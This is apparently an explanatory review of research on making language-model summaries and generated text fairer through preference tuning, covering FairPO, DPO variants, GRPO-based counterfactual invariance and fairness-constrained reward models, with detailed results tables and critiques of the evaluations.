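Here $x$ is the text of the reviews and $\hat{y}$ is the summary. A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, and the polarity of a text is the average over its sentences. The standard is closer to Proportional Representation than to Equal Coverage, because a product with mostly positive reviews should get a mostly positive summary. For political news, a similar classifier estimates whether a text is liberal or conservative.

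Lei and colleagues first trained a small model, Flan-T5-large, to imitate human-written summaries. They then tuned it by policy gradient, which changes the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat{y})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, averaged over summaries that the current model writes. This objective uses no pairs, so each summary affects the model in proportion to its own reward $R$.

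On product reviews, training with the polarity reward alone reduced the typical (root mean square) gap in polarity from 0.215 to 0.155, but ROUGE-1, measured against human-written summaries, fell from 29.2 to 25.2. A summary can evidently match the mood of the reviews while losing much of their content. Lei and colleagues therefore added rewards for similarity to the source text and for fluent language, weighted at 0.5 and 0.2, compared with 1.0 for polarity. With all three rewards, the gap was 0.182 and ROUGE-1 was 28.4.

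In one example, the reviews of a hiking boot had an average polarity of 0.72. Before calibration, the model's summary was all praise and scored 0.98. After calibration, the summary mentioned "some reports of blisters after a few months of use" and scored 0.77.

Li and colleagues included this method in their comparisons, but had to drop the part of training that imitates human-written summaries because their collections contain none. They also ran it offline, on summaries generated in advance, to match the other methods. The policy gradient formula requires summaries from the current model, and the pre-generated ones no longer meet this condition once training changes the model. For Mistral and Gemma 2, training was very unstable even with a learning rate of one billionth, a thousandth of the rate that Lei and colleagues used, so they have results only for Llama 3.1. The comparison is therefore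 weak evidence against policy gradients in their original form.

Newer work on summarisation uses a related but more stable method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), the model writes a group of summaries of the same documents, and a program scores each by how well it covers the right topics and keeps to the right length. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to write the summaries that scored above average and less likely to write the others. A limit on the size of each training step and a penalty for drifting from the reference model help keep training stable.

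A developer could use EC as the reward in GRPO, with the sign reversed so that fairer summaries get higher rewards. Three summaries with EC scores of 0.038, 0.056 and 0.094 would then get values of about +1.1, +0.3 and −1.3. The middle summary, which FairPO discards, would also contribute to training. But the program would have to score new summaries throughout training, and the reward would still not reflect which side each summary favours.

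### Training settings

FairPO needs little computing power by the standards of language models. Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each on a single Nvidia A6000 or A100 graphics processor. To save memory, they stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of the more usual 16, which halves the size of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 8 gigabytes.

They also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, was 16. The scaling factor, which determines how strongly the additions affect the model, was also 16. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It also suits DPO and FairPO because switching off the additions restores the original model, which can then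 serve as the reference model without a second copy in memory.

Training ran for two epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00005. A thousand pairs in batches of 16 make about 63 updates per epoch, or roughly 125 in total. Generating and scoring the summaries beforehand takes most of the work.

Li and colleagues chose the settings by performance on the validation sets and gave DPO and OPTune the same ones as FairPO, including the learning rate and number of epochs. This makes the comparison simpler, but it may slightly favour FairPO if the shared settings suit it best. FairPO also has a temperature and a discount factor that DPO lacks. Li and colleagues adjusted both for each model, and adjusted the temperature for each collection too.

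## How large were the gains on reviews and tweets?

FairPO made all three models fairer, and it reduced their consistent lean across summaries much more than the imbalance within single summaries. Li and colleagues tuned and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B separately on the Amazon reviews, the tweets labelled by ideology and those labelled by stance. They repeated the experiment on three random splits of the data.

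The table gives the averages over all collections and splits. Equal Coverage (EC) measures the imbalance within summaries, and Coverage Parity (CP) measures the lean across them. Lower scores are fairer on both measures, and the scores shown are 100 times the raw values.

| Version | Llama EC | Llama CP | Mistral EC | Mistral CP | Gemma EC | Gemma CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
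| Fairness prompt | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| Policy gradient | 5.07 | 1.27 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0.65 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

FairPO lowered EC by 12% and CP by 62% for Llama, by 21% and 73% for Mistral, and by 19% and 66% for Gemma. In an untuned Gemma summary, a group's coverage probability typically differed from the average for its set by about five percentage points, and tuning reduced that difference to about four.

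### Why did Coverage Parity improve so much more?

EC and CP fell by similar amounts in points. EC fell by 0.61 for Llama, 1.08 for Mistral and 0.96 for Gemma, while CP fell by 0.80, 1.14 and 0.89 respectively. The percentage drops differ because CP was much lower before tuning. The untuned models favoured different groups in different summaries, so most of the imbalance cancelled out, leaving only a small average bias. A small shift in the opposite direction can remove such a bias without making the individual summaries much fairer.

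Suppose a model summarises the reviews of four products, each with four positive and four negative reviews. Its coverage of the negative reviews is 9 points above average for the first product, 7 above for the second, 3 below for the third and 5 below for the fourth. The positive reviews have the same gaps in the other direction. EC is the average size of the gaps, (9 + 7 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 6. In CP, gaps above and below average offset each other, so it is (9 + 7 − 3 − 5) / 4 = 2.

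Now suppose that tuning moves every summary 2 points away from the complaints. The gaps for the negative reviews become +7, +5, −5 and −7. CP drops to zero, but EC is still 6, because the two summaries that already favoured praise now favour it more. To lower EC, the model would have to shrink the gap for each product, and each product needs a different correction.

Plain DPO, which ignores direction, shows the same pattern, lowering EC by 8% to 14% and CP by 28% to 54%. A likely reason is that if a model usually leans towards complaints, the fairest of its three summaries will often be the one that leans that way least. Training on the pairs then reduces the lean even without FairPO's weights.

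### Reviews improved more than tweets

The next table gives the range of scores across the three models for each collection. The last two columns show the scores, multiplied by 100, of the summaries that Li and colleagues built from source sentences in their earlier evaluation.

| Texts and score | Untuned | FairPO | Random sentences | Sentences chosen for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, EC | 7.95 to 8.36 | 6.18 to 6.87 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
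| Tweets by ideology, EC | 4.16 to 4.50 | 3.70 to 4.24 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Tweets by stance, EC | 2.81 to 2.98 | 2.10 to 2.50 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Reviews, CP | 1.89 to 2.83 | 0.42 to 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Tweets by ideology, CP | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Tweets by stance, CP | 0.96 to 1.41 | 0.43 to 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On the reviews, FairPO lowered EC by 14% to 26% and CP by about 80%. The smallest gains were on the tweets labelled by ideology, where EC fell by 6% to 11% and CP by 20% to 34%. The overall averages give each collection equal weight, but scores are larger on the reviews, so the reviews account for 59% to 74% of the overall gain in EC and 62% to 76% of the gain in CP. Someone who wants to summarise political tweets can therefore expect smaller gains than these averages.

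On the reviews, the tuned models were about as fair as random sentences by EC, and fairer by CP. On the tweets, they were still less fair by both scores. As with the untuned models, the comparison by EC probably favours the random sentences. The tuned models' EC on the reviews was still around four times that of the specially chosen sentences, which leaves room for improvement. No model could be expected to match those sentences, though, since the program that chose them had the group labels and optimised the score directly.

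By EC, the tuned models also matched or beat the best of the 13 models in the earlier evaluation, except that the tuned Llama fell slightly short on the reviews. Those 13 included GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. By CP, the tuned models were ahead only on the reviews.

Comparisons between the two evaluations are rough because they used different samples. In the earlier evaluation, untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.6 on EC and 0.8 on CP for the tweets labelled by stance. In the FairPO experiments, the same untuned model scored 2.98 and 1.41. Those differences are almost as large as the gains from tuning, which lowered the scores to 2.49 and 0.66. The two evaluations also used different versions of Mistral 7B.

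### How stable were the results?

FairPO's lead in the overall averages was consistent across the three splits. It had the best score in 17 of the 18 overall results (three models, three splits and two scores). The exception was Llama's EC on the third split, where OPTune scored 4.52 and FairPO 4.57.

The results for single collections varied more. On the reviews, CP improved greatly every time. The untuned models scored between 1.70 and 2.98, and the FairPO models between 0.11 and 0.89. But on the tweets labelled by ideology, untuned Llama's CP was 0.26 on the first split, 0.63 on the second and 0.87 on the third. With FairPO, its scores were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.71. The average improvement of 0.17 is small compared with the variation between splits. On the first split, Llama didn't improve and Gemma got worse, with its CP rising from 0.34 to 0.47.

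The evidence that FairPO reduces a consistent lean is good for reviews but weak for left, centre and right tweets, where CP also depends heavily on the choice of entailment model.

The three splits provide less evidence than three independent experiments would, because they all draw on the same tweets. Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer or larger models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* cites the FairPO paper but tests only prompts and reranking.

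### Where did other methods do better?

FairPO had the best score in 10 of 18 comparisons, counting each combination of model, dataset and metric as one. It came first in five of the six comparisons on reviews, but only five of the 12 on tweets. Li and colleagues write that FairPO outperforms the other methods for most models on all datasets. This is true of the reviews, but on the tweets labelled by stance, FairPO had the best EC only for Llama and the best CP only for Gemma.

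The closest competitor was OPTune, which gives more weight to pairs with a large gap in EC. For Llama, its overall EC was only 0.01 higher than FairPO's. OPTune had a lower EC than FairPO for Llama on the reviews (6.70 against 6.87), and for Mistral and Gemma on the tweets labelled by stance. FairPO had a clearer advantage in CP, with overall scores 28% to 34% lower than OPTune's. This fits the methods' designs, since OPTune's weights don't depend on which side a summary favours. Li and colleagues did not try OPTune's weights on pairs made by removing documents, so part of the difference could come from the pairs.

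Plain DPO beat FairPO for Mistral on the tweets labelled by ideology, on both EC (3.55 against 3.70) and CP (0.34 against 0.40).

The fairness prompt lowered overall CP by a surprising 39% to 52%, about as much as DPO, without any training. On the tweets labelled by stance, its CP was lower than FairPO's for Llama (0.29 versus 0.66) and Mistral (0.36 versus 0.43). For Gemma, it had the best CP on the tweets labelled by ideology. But it lowered overall EC by only 6% to 9%, so individual summaries remained almost as uneven as before.

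The prompt comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose results were also mixed. When they added a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's instructions, the share of summaries that failed their test of proportional representation fell from 51.1% to 47.5% for tweets about the allergy drug Claritin and from 72.7% to 67.0% for election tweets. For Yelp reviews, the share barely changed, from 21.80% to 21.73%.

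The policy gradient method hardly changed Llama's scores, and on the first split Llama's CP rose from 1.17 to 1.24. This is a poor test of the method, because Li and colleagues had to run it offline, without reference summaries and only on Llama. Lei and colleagues used the original version on political news, where it reduced the typical gap in polarity between summary and sources by about 15%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 43.8 to 43.7.

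### Which parts of FairPO matter?

Li and colleagues trained versions with only one of their two changes to DPO, either removing documents or weighting the summaries, to separate the effects of each. They did this only on the first split, so the DPO results used for comparison are also from that split.

| Training | Llama EC | Llama CP | Mistral EC | Mistral CP | Gemma EC | Gemma CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
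| Neither change (DPO) | 4.49 | 0.75 | 4.33 | 0.82 | 4.44 | 0.68 |
| Document removal only | 4.42 | 0.64 | 4.37 | 0.76 | 4.34 | 0.74 |
| Weights only | 4.54 | 0.54 | 4.47 | 0.71 | 4.26 | 0.31 |
| Both (FairPO) | 4.39 | 0.39 | 4.17 | 0.49 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

Adding the weights lowered CP for all three models, as intended, whether or not the pairs came from document removal. Their effect on EC was less predictable. On pairs from plain sampling, they raised EC for Llama and Mistral but lowered it for Gemma.

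Document removal improved EC most when combined with the weights, lowering it by 0.15 for Llama, 0.30 for Mistral and 0.11 for Gemma. With the ordinary DPO loss, the effect was smaller, and EC rose slightly for Mistral. The reason is unclear, but removal may produce pairs whose summaries differ more in the groups they favour, which would increase the weights' effect.

Gemma is an exception on CP. Its CP was 0.31 without document removal and 0.46 with it, and it was lower without removal on all three collections. A developer who tunes Gemma and cares mainly about a consistent lean might therefore do better with plain sampling, which is also simpler.

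Li and colleagues also tested the version with the weights inside the DPO loss. Its overall scores were worse than FairPO's for every model, by 0.03 to 0.29 on EC and 0.12 to 0.25 on CP.

All of these differences are small enough for chance to matter. FairPO's CP for Mistral was 0.49 on this split, 0.28 on the second and 0.53 on the third. The versions in the table share the same test sets, which removes some of the noise, but repeating the comparison on the other two splits could still change their order. The DPO row may also contain a copying error. Its published review scores for Llama and Gemma are identical (6.87 for EC and 1.04 for CP), which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

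### Did people find the summaries fairer?

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare FairPO with plain DPO. For each of the three models, they picked 10 pairs of summaries at random, 30 in all. Each pair had one summary from the DPO-tuned version of the model and one from the FairPO-tuned version. To keep the task simple, they used only products with no neutral Amazon reviews.

Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose the fairer summary in each pair, using the counting method from the card-reader example. To help them, GPT-4o mini had extracted a list of complaints and points of praise.

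The FairPO summary was fairer in 18 pairs, the DPO summary was fairer in 9, and three pairs had no winner. The workers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.40. Li and colleagues used bootstrapping and report that the difference is statistically significant. A simpler calculation gives weaker support, because FairPO would win at least 18 of the 27 decided pairs about one time in sixteen even if the two methods were equally good.

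The test compares two tuned versions of the model, so it gives some evidence that FairPO improves on DPO for reviews, but no direct evidence that people would notice an improvement over the original, untuned model. It also leaves out the tweets and OPTune, the method with the closest scores.

The differences between summaries can be hard to see. Li and colleagues print a sample task with two summaries of reviews of a red clutch bag. Both include praise for its original design and the space inside, as well as complaints from buyers who found it stiff and cheap-looking.

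Other printed examples show clearer changes. The hair-removal summary that ended by advising against the product came from the DPO-tuned Llama. The FairPO-tuned Llama summarised the same reviews without that advice and added that some buyers found the product effective. The change was in the negative direction for a Toshiba tablet, whose reviews the DPO-tuned Mistral called "generally positive" at the start of its summary and the FairPO-tuned Mistral called "mixed". Both summaries mentioned the same two complaints, about battery life and a defective device, so the workers' counting method would barely distinguish between them.

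### Did the summaries get worse in other ways?

A model that learns to improve one score may lose other qualities, such as accuracy. To check for this, Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2, a language model trained to evaluate other models' output. It compared summaries from before and after each treatment and picked the better one for fluency, relevance and factuality. AI judges can favour whichever text comes first, so it judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only consistent verdicts.

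The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the untuned model. A positive number means the judge preferred the tuned model's summaries more often.

| Model and quality | Fairness prompt | DPO | OPTune | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fluency | −15.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama, relevance | −19.2 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama, factuality | −24.4 | 2.8 | −6.9 | 2.9 |
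| Mistral, fluency | −0.4 | 5.1 | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Mistral, relevance | −6.0 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Mistral, factuality | −5.6 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma, fluency | −42.7 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemma, relevance | −50.8 | 1.1 | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| Gemma, factuality | −51.4 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 9.4 |

FairPO beat the untuned model on quality in all nine comparisons, though often narrowly. Li and colleagues cautiously describe the quality as comparable. DPO also beat the untuned model in every comparison, so the small improvement does not depend on FairPO's additions. Perhaps a summary that covers both sides also covers more of what the reviewers said, which a judge of relevance would reward.

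Prompting lost heavily on quality for Llama and Gemma. It gave Llama a low CP on the tweets labelled by stance, but the judge rated the prompted summaries as less fluent, relevant and accurate, which makes that result less attractive. The losses were much smaller for Mistral, and a developer who could not tune the model might accept them. Li and colleagues do not explain why the prompt worked so badly for Gemma.

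The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. *Prometheus 2* (2024) reports that the judge's 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people on 71% of one set of comparisons and 75% of another, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%. The judge is unlikely to be wrong about a gap as large as Gemma's 51 points, but a gap of two or three points is much less certain. All the published figures are multiples of 1/900, which suggests that the judge compared 300 pairs from each collection, enough for random mistakes to largely average out. A consistent preference for a certain style of summary would not average out, and could account for a lead of two or three points.

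## Has the approach worked on other texts and other kinds of bias?

Preference tuning has also improved summaries of political opinion and made a small model less likely to choose stereotyped answers. Results have been mixed for messages written for different audiences. None of the studies below used FairPO or Equal Coverage, and two of them changed the training objective.

### Summaries of one political side

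Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, gave a model left-leaning and right-leaning opinion pieces on the same topic and asked it to summarise only one side in a single sentence. Such a summary can leave out some of that side's arguments or credit it with arguments it never made. Ri and colleagues measure the first fault by coverage, the share of the side's key points that the summary includes, and the second by faithfulness, the share of the summary's points that the side's articles support. If the left's articles make five key points, and the summary includes two of them plus one point the articles don't support, coverage is 2/5 and faithfulness is 2/3.

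The researchers needed a program to estimate coverage and faithfulness so that they could rank summaries automatically. Five graduate students marked the key points in 50 documents, and the researchers used these to build 370 summaries with known scores. Some summaries included points from the opposing side or reversed what the articles had argued. When a language model rated coverage from 1 to 5, its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores, compared with 0.47 for a version of ROUGE. For faithfulness, AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, had a correlation of 0.65.

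The simplest use of such a score is reranking. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries, Qwen 2.5 14B rated each for coverage and faithfulness, and the program kept the highest-rated one. For DPO, the researchers used the same ratings to choose which of Llama's summaries to mark as chosen and which as rejected. They repeated the cycle of writing, rating and training, so later pairs came from a partly tuned model, whereas FairPO makes all its pairs before tuning starts.

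They also tried two elaborate forms of prompting. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own summary three times. In Multi-Agent Debate, three copies of the model read one another's summaries and revise their own over three rounds. Four politics students then extracted the key points from the articles and from 75 summaries per method. The table gives the average number of points per summary.

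| Method | Key points included | Key points left out | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

By the students' counts, coverage was 0.347 with the plain prompt, 0.410 with reranking and 0.437 with DPO. Faithfulness was 0.642, 0.673 and 0.724, in the same order. Reranking achieved about 70% of DPO's gain in coverage without any training, but only 38% of its gain in faithfulness. It also has to write and rate nine summaries each time, while the tuned model writes one. With only 75 summaries per method, the difference between reranking and DPO could be due to chance. The improvement over the plain prompt is less likely to be. Length doesn't explain that improvement, since the DPO summaries averaged 43 words and the plain ones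 41.

The methods ranked in the same order on the automatic scores. DPO raised coverage by 0.59 on the five-point scale and AlignScore's faithfulness rating by 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompting barely changed either score. Summaries from a debate among nine copies of the model eventually had slightly higher coverage than those from one version of the DPO model, but they remained less faithful.

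Both reranking and DPO did worse when Ri and colleagues ranked the summaries by ROUGE instead of Qwen's ratings. But in the test with known scores, Qwen rated the more faithful of two summaries higher only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. DPO still improved faithfulness in the students' counts, perhaps because the reversed claims in the test were harder to spot than the mistakes Llama usually makes.

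Coverage and faithfulness are scored separately for each side's summary, so neither measures whether the two sides are treated equally. A model that included 60% of the left's key points and 27% of the right's would have an average coverage of about 0.435, almost the same as the tuned model's, but it would be badly biased for readers who see the two summaries together. A developer who wanted equal treatment would have to score the two summaries jointly and prefer pairs with similar coverage.

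### Biased and less biased answers

An earlier study, *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), used DPO against stereotypes about groups of people. Allam wrote prompts likely to provoke prejudice about gender, race or religion, each with a biased and a less biased answer. One prompt asks for the qualities of a moral person. The less biased answer mentions honesty, compassion and respect, and the biased one requires Christian values and regular churchgoing. Allam used GPT-4 to write more examples and reviewed them, for a total of over 1,100. Each answer was written to be either biased or less biased, so no program had to rank the pairs.

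Allam trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, using several variants of DPO. Identity Preference Optimization, which sets a target for the margin between the two answers in each pair, worked best. Ordinary DPO keeps rewarding a larger margin, so it can fit a small set of pairs too closely.

One of the tests, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions give too little information to answer, and the correct choice is to say so. A model that relies on stereotypes will pick one of the people instead.

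| Test | Phi-2 | After tuning | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.65 | Higher |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 | Higher |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | 0.17 | 0.11 | Lower |
| BOLD, toxicity, all topics | 0.020 | 0.018 | Lower |
| BOLD, toxicity, race | 0.0144 | 0.0164 | Lower |
| BOLD, toxicity, religion | 0.0469 | 0.0613 | Lower |

Allam writes that the tuned model beat the original on all benchmarks, but toxicity rose by 14% on the BOLD prompts about race and by 31% on those about religion. Both were low to begin with. The BBQ result may also be somewhat inflated, because Allam used BBQ to choose the variant and its settings. The published accuracy combines questions that have an answer with those that don't, so we can't tell from it whether the model became less prejudiced or just more cautious.

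### When no single message looks biased

Allam could label answers one at a time because the bias was visible in each. One of the biased examples assumes that a nurse is "she" because nurses are usually women. Other biases appear only when outputs are compared, as with the care records of Mr and Mrs Smith. For example, a model might use confident claims about jobs to persuade a man to support clean energy and a gentle appeal about her family to persuade a woman, though either message could be fine by itself.

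Islam (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation*, studies this kind of bias in persuasive messages about climate change and vaccination. The groups are the people the messages address. The prompts combine two genders, four age groups, five US regions and either six climate themes or five vaccination themes, for 240 climate prompts and 200 vaccination prompts. These 440 prompts include 220 pairs that differ only in gender and 660 pairs that differ only in age.

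Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the original messages, and the 32-billion-parameter version revised them. In some versions of the method, the larger model revised both messages of a matched pair together, with instructions to keep their tone, certainty and pressure on the reader comparable. Islam trained several models on these revisions. For each prompt, their messages and the original formed a pool of five candidates, which had to pass a filter:

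- The message had to be between 45 and 170 words long.
- It could not widen the persuasion gap between the matched messages. This gap comes from an index of how much the wording conveys agency and certainty and how often it gives commands.
- A classifier had to give it at least 0.90 for how well it fitted the intended audience.
- The gaps in formality, emotion and word associations could grow only within set limits.

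The program then dropped any candidate if another was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form a Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means doing worse on another. The program chose among them using a weighted score. In the main experiments, this score counted only the persuasion gap and the fit to the audience, so the other measures served only as limits.

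The model first learned to imitate the winners. DPO then used the winner as the chosen message and the lowest-scoring candidate that had passed the filter as the rejected one. One version of DPO also required a score gap of at least 0.02 between the two and allowed almost no loss of fit from the original message. These pairs differ less sharply than FairPO's, because even the rejected message had to meet the fairness limits.

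The next table compares the untuned model with the two DPO versions on six of the ten measures. Lower is better except for fit.

| Measure | Climate: untuned | DPO | DPO, stricter | Vaccination: untuned | DPO | DPO, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion gap, gender | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.927 | 0.872 |
| Persuasion gap, age | 0.839 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.950 | 0.956 | 0.927 |
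| Formality gap, gender | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| Word-association gap, gender | 0.900 | 0.398 | 0.362 | 0.385 | 0.481 | 0.286 |
| Word-association gap, age | 1.153 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| Fit to the audience | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.951 |

On climate messages, the standard DPO version improved seven of the ten measures and the stricter version improved eight. On vaccination messages, the standard version improved only two and made six worse, while the stricter version improved five and made four worse. Although the method was the same for both topics, success on one did not reliably predict success on the other.

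No method was best on every measure. Standard DPO had the best results on four climate measures, but a model that only imitated revised messages had the smallest persuasion gap between men and women, 0.747. That model's fit to the audience fell to 0.925. On vaccination, a different imitation model had the smallest gap between men and women, also 0.747, but its word-association gap between age groups grew from 0.497 to 0.577. Islam therefore recommends choosing a model by several measures at once, with a limit on how much any of them may worsen.

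It is unclear how much DPO itself contributed, because both DPO versions began from a model already trained to imitate the winning summaries, and the published results don't include that model without DPO. This is least clear for a second set of experiments, in which Islam tuned Gemma 2 9B. The filter left 74 climate pairs and 28 vaccination pairs for standard DPO, and 35 and 14 for the stricter version. With one pass in batches of eight, 14 pairs allow only two updates, and the learning rate was a hundredth of FairPO's, so the preference step can hardly have changed that model.

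The results also come from one message per prompt and one training run per method, and the training examples appear to come from the same grid of prompts as the test examples. The same classifiers filtered the candidates and graded the tuned models. Islam took up this problem in a later study, *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*.

### Training on two versions of a prompt

A general-purpose reward can miss a difference between matched prompts, or make it larger. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, show how this happens in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts each answer's reward using the average and spread of the rewards for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a man at 4, 5 and 6, and three answers to a woman who asked the same question at 1, 2 and 3. After the adjustment, both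 sets become −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so training gets no signal that the woman's answers are worse. DPO also misses this difference, because both outputs in a pair respond to the same prompt.

The reward model can also be biased. Demir and colleagues took answers that mentioned neither race nor gender and had Skywork, a widely used reward model, score each one under two versions of the prompt that differed in race or gender. The same answer scored higher under the white version than the black version 69% of the time, and higher under the male version than the female version 74% of the time. Most of this preference raises every answer to a prompt equally, so it cancels out in GRPO. But answers also gained a little extra, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, when scored under the version they were written for. GRPO therefore rewards a model for tailoring its answers to race and gender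 even when neither matters.

To train against this, the researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 pairs, the detail should make no difference to the response, as in a request for cooking instructions. In 379, it should change the response, as in a request for notable female filmmakers. In the other 466, either is acceptable. The main experiments used only the first kind and compared four additions to GRPO.

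*Response Matching* penalises the model for giving the next word different probabilities under the two prompts when the preceding words of the response are the same. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" instead of "she".

*Reward Symmetrization* scores an answer under its own prompt, swaps any race or gender words in the answer, scores the result under the prompt for the other group, and uses the average. An answer that depends on the group loses credit if it scores badly under the other prompt. But an answer that scores 10 and 2 still averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

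*Reward Expectation Matching* compares the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts, $\mu$ and $\mu'$, and tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu-\mu')^2$$

The weakness is that rewards for different prompts have no common scale. A reward model learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so adding five points to every answer about women would not change its training loss. A gap between $\mu$ and $\mu'$ may therefore come from the scoring rather than the answers.

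*Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* removes this problem by making each comparison under a single prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's answers to them, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ swaps the words for race or gender. If $x$ is the woman's prompt, the first term compares the reward for the advice the model gives to men, reworded for a woman, with the reward for the advice it gives to women. Any shift the reward model applies to the woman's prompt affects both averages, so it cancels.

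The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, then trained it for 1,000 steps with plain GRPO or one of the four additions. Plain GRPO made the answers more helpful but more biased. It produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval, which compares yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, for people of different groups. Its answers also got the lowest grades from three language models, which judged whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would be the same for another group, and whether the answer commented needlessly on race or gender.

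All four additions reduced these problems while reaching about the same helpfulness as plain GRPO, and the transformed version had the best overall grade. Bias still grew with all four, but more slowly, and Reward Expectation Matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap far above that of the model before GRPO. Stopping training earlier would not solve the problem, because the starting model was even-handed but unhelpful.

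Response Matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on longer answers. When asked about the role of a male change-management executive, one model trained this way listed duties such as handling resistance and measuring results. When asked about a female one, it began similarly but soon called her an "Inclusion Champion" who measures gender outcomes. Even plain GRPO appeared unbiased on BBQ, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have missed the harm the training had done.

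The grades are also limited because the bias lies in the difference between two answers, but each judge saw only one and had to imagine the same prompt with the group changed. Agreement between the judges was only fair, with an average kappa of 0.26 on prompts where the group should make no difference. However, a direct comparison of rewards supports the ranking. The reward model's preference for answers written for the group in the prompt was smaller with all four additions than with plain GRPO.

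The researchers also trained models on a mixture that included prompts where race or gender does matter. The two additions they tried on this mixture still earned better grades than plain GRPO, but their DiscrimEval gaps were just as large. The transformed version also answered fewer questions correctly when the law or the facts called for different treatment. Teaching a model to ignore a detail in some cases may make it less likely to use that detail when it matters.

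Matched prompts can be used with DPO too. Demir and colleagues describe earlier methods that remove the irrelevant detail from a prompt, then mark as preferred the response closest to the model's answer to the cleaned prompt. This works only if the model answers the cleaned prompt well. For summaries, Rickman's paired care records would suit either approach.

### Constraints on the reward model

Another way to deal with a biased reward model is to constrain it while it learns. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose a method, FARO, that does this using preference data with demographic labels. For each pair of answers, the reward model estimates the probability $p$ that a person would prefer the answer that the person did in fact choose. FARO averages this probability within each group $i$ and limits how far the averages can differ from that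 of a reference group:

$$q_i=\mathbb{E}[\,p\mid S=i\,],\qquad |q_1-q_i|\le\gamma_i$$

$S$ is the group label and $\gamma_i$ is the largest gap the developer will accept. If the average is 0.80 for men and 0.65 for women, the gap is 0.15, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. Comparing every group with one reference group keeps the number of limits manageable when there are many groups.

Training then solves

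$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi)$$

The reward model's parameters are $\phi$, its usual loss is $L$, and $C$ measures how far it exceeds the limits. The penalties $\lambda$ rise for as long as a limit is exceeded, so training puts increasing weight on reducing the excess.

This version is called demographic parity. A second version, equalized odds, compares groups separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. A third compares groups only among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Choi and colleagues call this third version counterfactual fairness, but unlike the method of Demir and colleagues, it does not compare two versions of a prompt.

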